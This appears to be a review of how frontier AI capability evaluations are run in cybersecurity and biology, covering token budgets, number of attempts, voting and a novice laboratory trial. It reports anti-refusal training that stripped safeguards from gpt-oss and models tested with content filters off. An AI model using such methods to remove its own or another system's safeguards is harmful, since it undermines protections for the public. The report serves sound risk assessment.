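Evaluators can fill in every row from one experiment. They run every attempt with the 50-million limit, record how many tokens had been used at each success, and work out what each lower limit would have produced. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit, which may not hold if the scaffold shows the agent how many tokens remain. An agent with 2 million left may hurry where one with 48 million would explore.

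The lowest point suits an attacker who can retry unnoticed and wants the cheapest break-in, but it doesn't show the most that the model can do. In the example, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time at the cheapest limit and 30% at the highest, so an attacker with only one chance would pay for the highest. If the average over a benchmark's tasks is lowest at 10 million tokens, evaluators who stop there will also miss every task that the model needs more tokens to solve. To rule out a capability, they should instead set the limit by what the attacker could afford, as Irregular advises.

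### One procedure on seven benchmarks

AISI and Irregular left open whether larger budgets also help outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI studied that question using three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), dating from May 2025 to March 2026.

The six models worked on five benchmarks in the same simple ReAct scaffold, with high reasoning effort. They could run commands and Python code on three benchmarks but had no tools on the other two, which were question-and-answer benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five with oracle feedback (the model learns whether its submission is correct) and five without.

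McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI had collected on two cyber benchmarks, using a very similar procedure but only with oracle feedback. Ten models had tried a set of 71 CTF tasks, and five had tried The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Some of these models were also in the main experiment, so the study covered 12 models in total, the newest of which was Claude Mythos Preview.

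| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Token limit in the study | Usual limit elsewhere | Average gain beyond the usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million | 1 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Expert knowledge | 100 | 5 million | 64,000 | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | 10 million | Up to 7.3 million | 1.3 points |
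| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million | Up to 16 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical advice | 100 | 10 million | 16,000 | 0.3 points |
| Cyber CTFs | Security puzzles | 71 | 50 million | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Network attack | 1 | 100 million | – | – |

The gains on FrontierMath and HLE varied widely between models. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so solving one more task every time would add 8.3 points. The gain on TerminalBench looks small partly because the comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens, almost three-quarters of the way to the limit.

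McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each model was still improving when it reached the limit. They compared its performance at the full limit with its performance at half of it, and counted the model as still improving if the difference was equivalent to at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models were still improving on the cyber CTFs, as were all six on TerminalBench and three of the five on The Last Ones. On HealthBench, all six had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The results on the other three benchmarks were mixed.

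The test is easy to pass. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 0.3 percentage points between half the limit and the full limit is enough. A model makes 355 attempts, five at each of the 71 CTF tasks, so it needs only two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens. The result for the ten models shows that even a limit of 50 million tokens cuts off some successes, but not how many.

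A low limit can also hide progress from one generation of models to the next. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two attempts, to exclude lucky successes. This analysis left out The Last Ones, which is a single task. Newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks included, with especially large gains on FrontierMath and the cyber CTFs. On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models also solved their unlocked tasks more consistently.

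On the cyber CTFs, newer models also used fewer tokens. The regression implies that the newest model needed about a quarter of the oldest model's output tokens to solve a task of average difficulty. On the 27 tasks that every model unlocked, it needed about 40%. The same token limit is therefore less restrictive for a newer model on the same task. But once newer models began to succeed, they also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so a low limit can hide more of their ability on harder tasks. To track progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range.

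### Repeated submissions and oracle feedback

An agent that submits a wrong answer may have most of its budget left. McFadyen and colleagues let it use the rest on further submissions. After each one, they used a standard prompt to have the agent consider whether its approach was likely to be right, and then refine its answer or try something substantially different. To prevent endless repetition, a second model compared the answers whenever the agent made three or more submissions in a row without using its other tools, and ended the attempt if all the answers meant the same thing. On FrontierMath, this check also covered submissions with other work in between.

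With oracle feedback, the attempt ended at the first fully correct submission. Without it, the agent kept working until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself. In both conditions, the attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the best-scoring submission counted.

The no-feedback score therefore doesn't show that the agent could tell which of its answers was right. An agent that submitted five different answers would get full credit if the third was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Results did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer kept it. If an attacker would have to use whatever the agent produced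 last, evaluators should score the last submission.

Repeated submissions helped on all five benchmarks. The average gain over the first submission ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on HLE. Oracle feedback clearly increased the success rate on only two benchmarks, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On HLE, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without, and on SWE-Bench Pro they added 16.0 with feedback and 12.7 without.

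HLE questions have short exact answers, and the agents had no tools for checking their answers. When an agent learned that an answer was wrong, it knew to keep looking. An agent that can run its own code already has some information about whether its answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE so that agents could not succeed by guessing.

The cyber data contain no attempts without oracle feedback, so they can't show how much it helped. In a CTF it may add little, since the agent can usually recognise a flag by its format. It could matter more if the attacker's goal is harder to recognise.

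Few published results include enough detail to tell which procedure the testers used. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including system cards, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit, 34 did not state the number of attempts per task and 28 did not state the number of submissions allowed per attempt.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

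With a fixed amount to spend on a task, evaluators can buy depth (one long attempt) or width (several short ones). The arithmetic is simplest if all tasks are equally hard. Suppose one attempt of 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. The same tokens would pay for ten attempts of 5 million each. If each of these succeeds with probability p, at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. This is greater than 30% when

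p > 1 − 0.7^(1/10) ≈ 3.5%

If each short attempt succeeds 5% of the time, ten of them have a 40% chance of producing at least one success and are a better choice than the long attempt. If each succeeds 2% of the time, that chance falls to 18%, and the long attempt is better.

The short attempts have a harder standard to meet when the long attempt is already reliable:

| Success rate of one long attempt | Success rate each of ten short attempts must exceed |
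|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 20.6% |

Differences in difficulty between tasks can change whether one long attempt (depth) or many short ones (width) will solve more of them. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so one long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If every task is equally hard, 25 short attempts succeed at least once on 72% of tasks, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But if the model always solves one task in twenty with 2 million tokens and never solves the others, 25 short attempts still solve only 5% of tasks, while one long attempt solves 30%. Evaluators therefore need the results for each task, not just the average success rates, to choose between depth and width.

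McFadyen and colleagues used the attempts they had already run on their five main benchmarks to calculate how often one attempt with the whole budget succeeded, and how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded when each had a tenth of the budget. The percentages below are for the full token limit on each benchmark, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | One attempt with the whole budget | Ten attempts with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
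|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

Dividing the budget among more attempts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where starting again uses few tokens because the agent has no files to read or programs to build. On the other three, each attempt needs a minimum number of tokens to succeed at all. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when each had at least 2.3 million tokens. At lower budgets, the ten attempts ran out of tokens before finishing the work.

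Newer models gained less from width on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Based on the break-even table, part of the reason may be that a model that already succeeds in most long attempts has less to gain from restarting. But with only six models, a trend as strong as the one on TerminalBench, the strongest of the five, would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

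The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues had at most ten attempts per task, the minimum for estimating pass@10, and reached ten only by pooling attempts with and without oracle feedback. On the 12 FrontierMath tasks, a difference of 2.8 points is too small to show that width helps.

This analysis excludes the cyber tasks, so it doesn't show whether ten short attempts at a CTF would beat one long one. TerminalBench is the closest substitute, since its agents also work at a command line, but its tasks are not attacks. AISI's pass rates at 50 million tokens don't provide this comparison either, because raising the limit increases the total token budget as well as the length of each attempt.

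Evaluators who are unsure how to divide the budget can start with long attempts, because short ones don't show whether the agent would have succeeded later. A 50-million-token attempt also records what the agent had achieved after 5 million tokens, so ten long attempts are enough to estimate the results of ten short ones too. If nearly all successes in the long attempts come early, evaluators can lower the limit and spend the remaining budget on more attempts.

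### Time horizons under a token limit

Token limits also affect single-number measures of a model's ability, such as the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. AISI and Irregular report that larger limits raised their horizon estimates meaningfully, and conclude that earlier estimates made with smaller budgets were too low.

A rough calculation shows how much the token limit could affect a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose the model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the human working time doubles, and rises by 3.5 points each time the token limit doubles. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is 4.3 doublings, which adds about 15 points. That offsets 1.5 doublings in task length, so the same model's horizon rises from 2 hours to about 5 hours 40 minutes.

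If evaluators measured last year's models at 2.5 million tokens and this year's at 50 million, part of the apparent progress would come from the larger budget. Keeping every model at 2.5 million avoids that error, but would probably make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of large budgets.

The same problem affects comparisons between developers. AISI compared open models (whose weights anyone can download) with closed ones by giving each model five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable closed models from four months earlier. That is evidence of a four-month gap at 2.5 million tokens. For a well-funded attacker using up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the gap would be longer if the closed models gained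 more from the higher limit than GLM-5.2 did, and shorter if they gained less.

### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Long attempts matter most in cyber ranges. In The Last Ones, the score is the share of the 32 steps that the agent completes, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected internal database.

McFadyen and colleagues used results with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Three of the five models were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving early, apparently because it could get no further. Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but close to the end of the attack. The evidence is weak because it comes from one range and five attempts per model. A model would count as still improving if it completed a single extra step in the second half of the budget in just one attempt.

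Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. These results show that all three could complete the attack, but they are weak evidence that the later Mythos was more reliable than the other two. If two models had the same true success rate and succeeded nine times in total over 10 attempts each, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 37% of the time.

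Zero Energy is much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with the weakly defended network in The Last Ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems and a dedicated workstation for privileged administration. The agent starts on an attacker's machine with network access but no login credentials. It has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's administrator account. AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond this goal.

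AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. Two of OpenAI's models completed it every time:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
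| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's median run would have used about 187 million if the two models cost the same per token, but their prices may differ. According to Mathur, an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The 95% lower bound on the success rate is 78% for 12 successes in 12 runs and 76% for 11 in 11.

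A smaller budget would have produced very different scores. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, so the model would have scored 0 out of 12 under AgentCyberRange's two-hour timeout. Since half of its runs used at least 73.1 million tokens, a limit of 50 million would have allowed at most six successes. A limit of 2.5 million, about 3% of the median, would almost certainly have allowed none.

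Dividing the budget would probably have had the same effect. The fastest run cost about $50, roughly 30% of the median. If the price per token was similar across runs, it used about 22 million tokens. Ten attempts of 7.3 million tokens would each have ended well short of that. On this range, an evaluator who made ten short attempts instead of one long one would probably have reported a pass@10 of zero for a model that succeeds almost every time with enough tokens.

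GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range separates the two generations under AISI's conditions. They would be stronger evidence that Sol lacks the ability if it had stopped making progress long before its attempts ended than if it had still been advancing. AISI also treats the Astra results as a minimum, and Help Net Security reports that better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

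Because of the setup error, it is uncertain how large a budget the intended task requires. A misconfigured router let the agents fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services directly, so they could skip AISI's intended first stage, breaking into the company's external machines. An agent starting from outside would have to spend tokens on that stage and might fail there. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

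GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. AISI's earlier runs of up to 50 million tokens cost $10 on average, or 20 cents per million if every run used its full budget. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the Zero Energy figures use public prices, so an attacker with cheaper computing could pay less. Even at public prices, 12 runs at $168 each cost only about $2,000.

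Evaluators may be shorter of time than of money. Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours add up to roughly 185 hours, so AISI must have run several at once. But running attempts in parallel doesn't shorten any single attempt. If a developer gives evaluators three days before a release, and an attempt takes 42.6 hours, as GPT-6 Astra's did, they have time for only one round. If the harness has a fault, they can't fix it and start again.

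A long attack also gives defenders more time to notice it. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, so success after 15 hours there doesn't show that an agent could stay undetected that long in a monitored company. Against a live target, evaluators should limit the attempt both by cost and by how long an intruder could plausibly go unnoticed.

### When a larger budget adds little

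Longer attempts don't always help much. On SWE-Bench Pro, the six models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points when the token limit rose from about 16 million to 30 million. On HealthBench, they gained the same amount even though the limit rose from 16,000 to 10 million. AISI and Irregular also cite work by METR suggesting that gains at high token budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

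How the attempts ended helps explain these results. On SWE-Bench Pro with oracle feedback, 68.7% of attempts succeeded, 31.0% ended because the agent was repeating an answer, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Almost every failed attempt therefore ended before reaching the token limit, and raising the limit could not have helped. On HealthBench, at least 99.5% of attempts ended in repetition. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 39% of failed attempts ran out of tokens even with feedback, and all six models were still improving at the limit.

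When agents have stopped using their budget, the flat curve reflects the procedure as well as the model. Another scaffold might have pushed them to try a new approach, and the rule that ended repetitive attempts could have stopped a few agents that would have recovered. But the curve may also be flat because HealthBench mostly tests knowledge, and more tokens don't supply missing knowledge unless the agent can look it up.

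A flat curve is good evidence that raising the limit within the tested range, in the same harness, would add little to the average score. But the evidence is weak if few attempts were still running. If 200 attempts are unfinished at 25 million tokens and none succeeds by 50 million, the 95% upper bound on the rate of late success is 1.5%. If only five are unfinished, the bound is 45%.

It is much weaker evidence about what happens beyond the limit. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate stayed at zero for more than five hours and then rose to 100%. An evaluator who stopped after five hours would have recorded a score of zero, although a record of intermediate steps might have shown that the agent was getting closer. An average over many tasks can hide a similar jump, because a single hard task that becomes solvable at 70 million tokens barely changes the score of a 100-task benchmark,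 even if that task is the one that matters for the threshold.

Before treating a flat curve as the limit of a model's ability, evaluators should count the failed attempts that ran out of tokens and read the end of each. If an agent was still finding new information when its tokens ran out, evaluators can let that attempt continue with several times the original limit. If the agents all stopped by themselves, changing the prompt or tools is a better test than increasing the budget.

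## Testing biology: search tools, voting and answers no program can check

Many biology tests have no equivalent of a CTF flag to show which attempt worked. If a model gives a novice twelve explanations for a failed experiment and three are right, pass@12 counts the question as solved, but the extra answers help only if the novice has some way to pick out a correct one.

### Voting

The simplest way to choose among a model's answers is to take the most common one. Consensus@k measures how often that answer is correct when the model gives k answers. If two answers tie, evaluators can pick one at random. An attacker could use the same method, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

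Voting is easiest when questions have fixed answer options. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing before counting votes.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the one the model gives most often. For example, a model might answer two questions with four options each. On question A, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20%. On question B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40%, and the other two 15% each. Voting over many attempts will usually pick the right answer on A and the wrong answer on B.

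| Answers sampled | A: pass@k | A: consensus@k | B: pass@k | B: consensus@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 50.9% | 83.2% | 31.0% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 61.7% | 97.2% | 30.4% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | About 99% | Almost 100% | About 11% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Voting moves the score towards 100% on question A but towards zero on question B, where the wrong answer nearly always wins a large enough vote. Pass@k rises towards 100% on both questions, so evaluators can't tell from it that voting will fail on B.

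Voting does its damage on B slowly, as the number of votes grows. In a small vote, the two rarer wrong answers seldom win, and the right answer gains some of their share. An evaluator who stopped at ten votes would see almost no change from a single answer and might conclude that voting does no harm.

As k grows, consensus@k on a whole benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. If half the questions were like A and half like B, a single answer would score 35% on average, and a vote over a very large number of answers would score 50%.

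In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested voting with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. Voting over more attempts did not improve the score on a multiple-choice biology test. The model may have given the same answer nearly every time, or gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others. The vote counts for each question would show which explanation is right.

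Voting also raises human scores. OpenAI used two expert baselines for a 60-question test of tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that papers leave out). The median expert scored 57%, while the most common expert answer to each question was right 80% of the time. All the models in OpenAI's o1 system card of December 2024 beat the median expert, but none beat the score from expert voting.

### Letting a model or an expert choose

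Voting almost never finds a right answer that the model gives only rarely. A selector that reads the answers might. In selection by a model, the evaluators go through four steps:

1. The model under test writes k answers, each from a fresh start.
2. A second model, or the same one in a new conversation, reads them without seeing the answer key.
3. It scores each answer, or compares them in pairs, and names a winner.
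4. The evaluators grade only the winner.

The resulting score is

pass@k × the chance that the selector picks a right answer when there is one

If each answer is right 20% of the time, pass@10 is 89.3%. If a selector then picks a right answer half the time when at least one of the ten is right, the score is 44.6%.

Expert selection follows the same steps, with a trained person in place of the second model. The experts who grade the winner should not be the ones who chose it. Otherwise, a mistake that led an expert to choose a bad protocol would also lead them to give it a good grade.

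An invented example shows how much the selector's skill matters. Suppose 20% of a model's protocols would work, and three selectors each approve 90% of the working ones but different shares of the bad ones.

| Selector | Bad protocols approved | Chance that an approved protocol works |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 80% | 22% |
| Second model | 30% | 43% |
| Expert | 10% | 69% |

Generating more protocols does not change the last column. Replacing the novice's judgement with the expert's triples the chance of success. But the expert needs reasonable protocols to choose from. If only 5% of the protocols would work, about 32% of those an expert approved would work.

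Whoever selects among a model's answers should have the skill that the threat model assumes. When an expert selects, the score overstates the help a novice would get, so it doesn't suit a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1, which covers known weapons. It is a better fit for novel-weapon thresholds, which usually assume a skilled user. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, expert teams decided what went into their reports before graders marked them, so the grades already include expert selection.

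A model used to select or grade answers can also favor answers that fit its own errors. OpenAI used to test whether a model could design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, with the designs scored by a prediction program called BPNet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company is retiring the test because a higher score might reflect either better biology or a model that had learned to imitate BPNet's errors. Taking the highest-scoring of many designs would make this problem worse, because that design is more likely to be one that BPNet overrates.

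There is little public evidence on how much model selection helps in biology. Wallace and colleagues tried a version of it in cybersecurity, in which the agent proposed several next actions at each step and then chose one. The gain was small, and none of the extra methods they tried on cyber tasks added more than four percentage points.

Some products already combine several lines of reasoning before showing the user an answer. OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as using "parallel test time compute". An evaluator counts a single answer from such a model as one attempt, but producing it may have taken as much compute as several ordinary attempts, so a report of the model's pass@1 should state the compute setting.

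### OpenAI's biology scores

In August 2024, OpenAI used voting to score GPT-4o on the tacit-knowledge test, reporting 69% at consensus@10. By August 2025, Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, were treating consensus as optional and separate from their main results, so the company's headline scores seem to have stopped relying on voting within about a year. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used pass@1 for the DNA test and pass@4 for a test on proteins. Comparing GPT-4o's 69% with a later model's single-answer score would favor GPT-4o if voting had raised its score.

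OpenAI relies on four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting for its High threshold in biology. Two use fixed options, and the virology test is the stricter one because the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The other two use short free-text answers. In the table, the expert threshold is the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores, except on the tacit-knowledge test, where it is the score of the panel's vote.

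| Test | Expert threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1%, refusals counted as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is an upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. On the tacit-knowledge test, the two Astra scores equal 38 and 54 right answers out of 60, so whether the model is above or below the threshold depends on how refusals are scored. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training, which made the model refuse more often.

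OpenAI treats both GPT-5.6 and Astra as High. It also thinks two of the three tests on which they beat the threshold may be saturated, meaning that evaluators can learn little from the remaining errors about how models differ.

ProtocolQA is the exception, but a score below the experts' is weak reassurance. The threshold comes from 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience, while the policy concerns help to novices. A model that solves 41% of such problems could still do far better on them than a novice would. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of OpenAI's earlier tests, examines whether each test is clearly easier than helping a novice. If it isn't, a model could fail the test and still be dangerous. The critique also applies this criticism to the tacit-knowledge test, whose questions OpenAI deliberately made obscure.

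### What browsing and extra training added to gpt-oss

A novice or a model with a search tool can also check an answer by looking it up. The gpt-oss study is one of the few public attempts to measure how much search and other elicitation methods add to a model's performance in biology. Wallace and colleagues retrained the model as if they were attackers with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

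They started with anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. In a further round of training, they rewarded the model for solving biology problems while using a web browser. The problems came from public and internal question sets and from laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors.

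The results differed widely between tests.

| Test | Expert level | gpt-oss after all the training |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form answers on biological threats | About 20% | Rose from almost 0% to above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below o3, clearly above other open models |

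The first row mostly reflects a change in willingness, since the released model scored almost zero on the long-form test because it refused every question. On TroubleshootingBench, the original gpt-oss was already clearly ahead of the other open models, so the extra training doesn't explain that lead. Wallace and colleagues wrote training data specifically for finding errors in protocols, but the model was still worse than the experts at finding them.

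They credit most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and browsing. The anti-refusal version of the model shows the effect of anti-refusal training alone. The effect of browsing is harder to separate from that of biology training, because the model practised both in the same round.

The order in which evaluators add the changes also affects how much each one seems to contribute. Suppose a model that refuses everything scores 0% with or without a browser. After anti-refusal training, it scores 20% without one and 35% with one. The browser seems to contribute nothing if evaluators add it before the anti-refusal training, but 15 points if they add it after. To separate the effects, they need to test all eight combinations of refusals, browser and extra training, with each one on or off.

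Wallace and colleagues also trained a version for cybersecurity, where the browser added almost nothing. The agent did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals, the other main source of improvement in biology, could not help either. Many of the biology questions depend on a published fact. A search engine does not fix the main causes of failure in the cyber tasks, where the agents mostly managed time badly, misused tools or gave up too early.

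Search tools also make it easier to cheat. On ProtocolQA, the researchers blocked websites such as protocols.io, where a browsing model could have found the original version of each altered protocol. TroubleshootingBench avoids the problem by using procedures that scientists wrote down after using them themselves and that nobody could find online.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with other models was not quite fair. They did not retrain the rival open models, so those models' worst-case scores would be higher than the ones in the study. This weakens the claim that gpt-oss was ahead of its rivals, but strengthens the conclusion that mattered for the release, that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download.

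### Agents with laboratory software

Newer biology tests give the model tools beyond a browser. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agentic tasks relevant to biosecurity, follows design principles that include access to relevant tools and precisely specified human baselines. The paper also recommends choosing tasks that match successive steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate the chance of completing the whole path.

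*BioAgent Bench* (2026) tests agents on bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data with software. The leading agents complete standard analyses at high rates without an elaborate scaffold, but they choose input files by shallow rules, fail to check their inputs properly and get distracted by irrelevant material. They can therefore produce a plausible result from the wrong data, and a novice would have no reason to doubt it.

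For this reason, *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) recommends grading the process as well as the outcome. An agent shouldn't get full credit for a right answer if it skipped a required tool, invented evidence or left a workflow that nobody can rerun, and a careful workflow doesn't excuse a wrong conclusion. This rule makes sense for judging whether a result is reliable, but an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could get should also report how often the final answer was right.

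OpenAI uses tool-based prediction tests for its Critical threshold. In the virus-shell test, the model receives 5,000 measured sequences and must rank about 1,000 new ones, using Python and web search. A perfect ranking scores 1. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, 0.529 and 0.528, below the provisional threshold of 0.600 but well above a simple baseline of 0.288. Because three generations of models scored almost the same, the data or the tools may be limiting performance. Evaluators could test this by adding the specialised protein and DNA models that OpenAI supplies in another of its tests.

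SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tests OpenAI's models before release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol with OpenAI's content filters switched off beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge benchmarks. One of SecureBio's agentic tests measures how well an agent can rebuild a published biological AI model from the paper describing it. In the Astra card, a version of Astra trained not to refuse reaches 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. The July card reported 85% for a version of Sol, but the tasks or the model version may have changed, so the 85% is not evidence that Sol was better than Astra.

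A full score on a biology task doesn't establish that the proposed method would work well in practice. On one ABC-Bench task, Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both grading criteria. SecureBio's experts read the answer and doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable in practice.

### The laboratory trial

The most direct way to find out whether novices can use a model's answers is to test them in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

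The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on harmless versions of the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no protocol, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. On growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates on this task narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

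The trial is weak evidence that models made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

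Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through most procedures.

The DNA assembly task illustrates the selection problem. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than people without them, but did not make a correct request any sooner. The models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments or chemicals, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. People who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells and good technique look like.

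The participants could use o3, which beat the retrained gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's biology tests. So a model can do well on written troubleshooting and still give novices little measurable help in the laboratory. The gap between test scores and practical help may have narrowed since. Astra's score on SecureBio's virology test is the highest the organisation has recorded, agents can now do some of the sequence analysis that the 2025 models got wrong, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI models. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its decision to treat its models as High.

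### When each attempt takes days

Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts at every task, but the time available still limited the number. If each attempt takes ten days and has to finish before the next begins, only five fit in eight weeks.

Making hundreds of attempts at a task is realistic in cybersecurity but not in a laboratory. Using a method they call naive, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional CTFs. A computer can run those attempts in parallel, but a person who could make one physical attempt a week would need about seven years to make that many.

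Evaluators should set k by the number of physical attempts the attacker could make, not by the number of answers the model can write. Generating twelve protocols may cost a few dollars in tokens. If each test costs $2,000 and takes two weeks, and each protocol has a 10% chance of working, an attacker testing one at a time would need $20,000 and 20 weeks on average to get a success.

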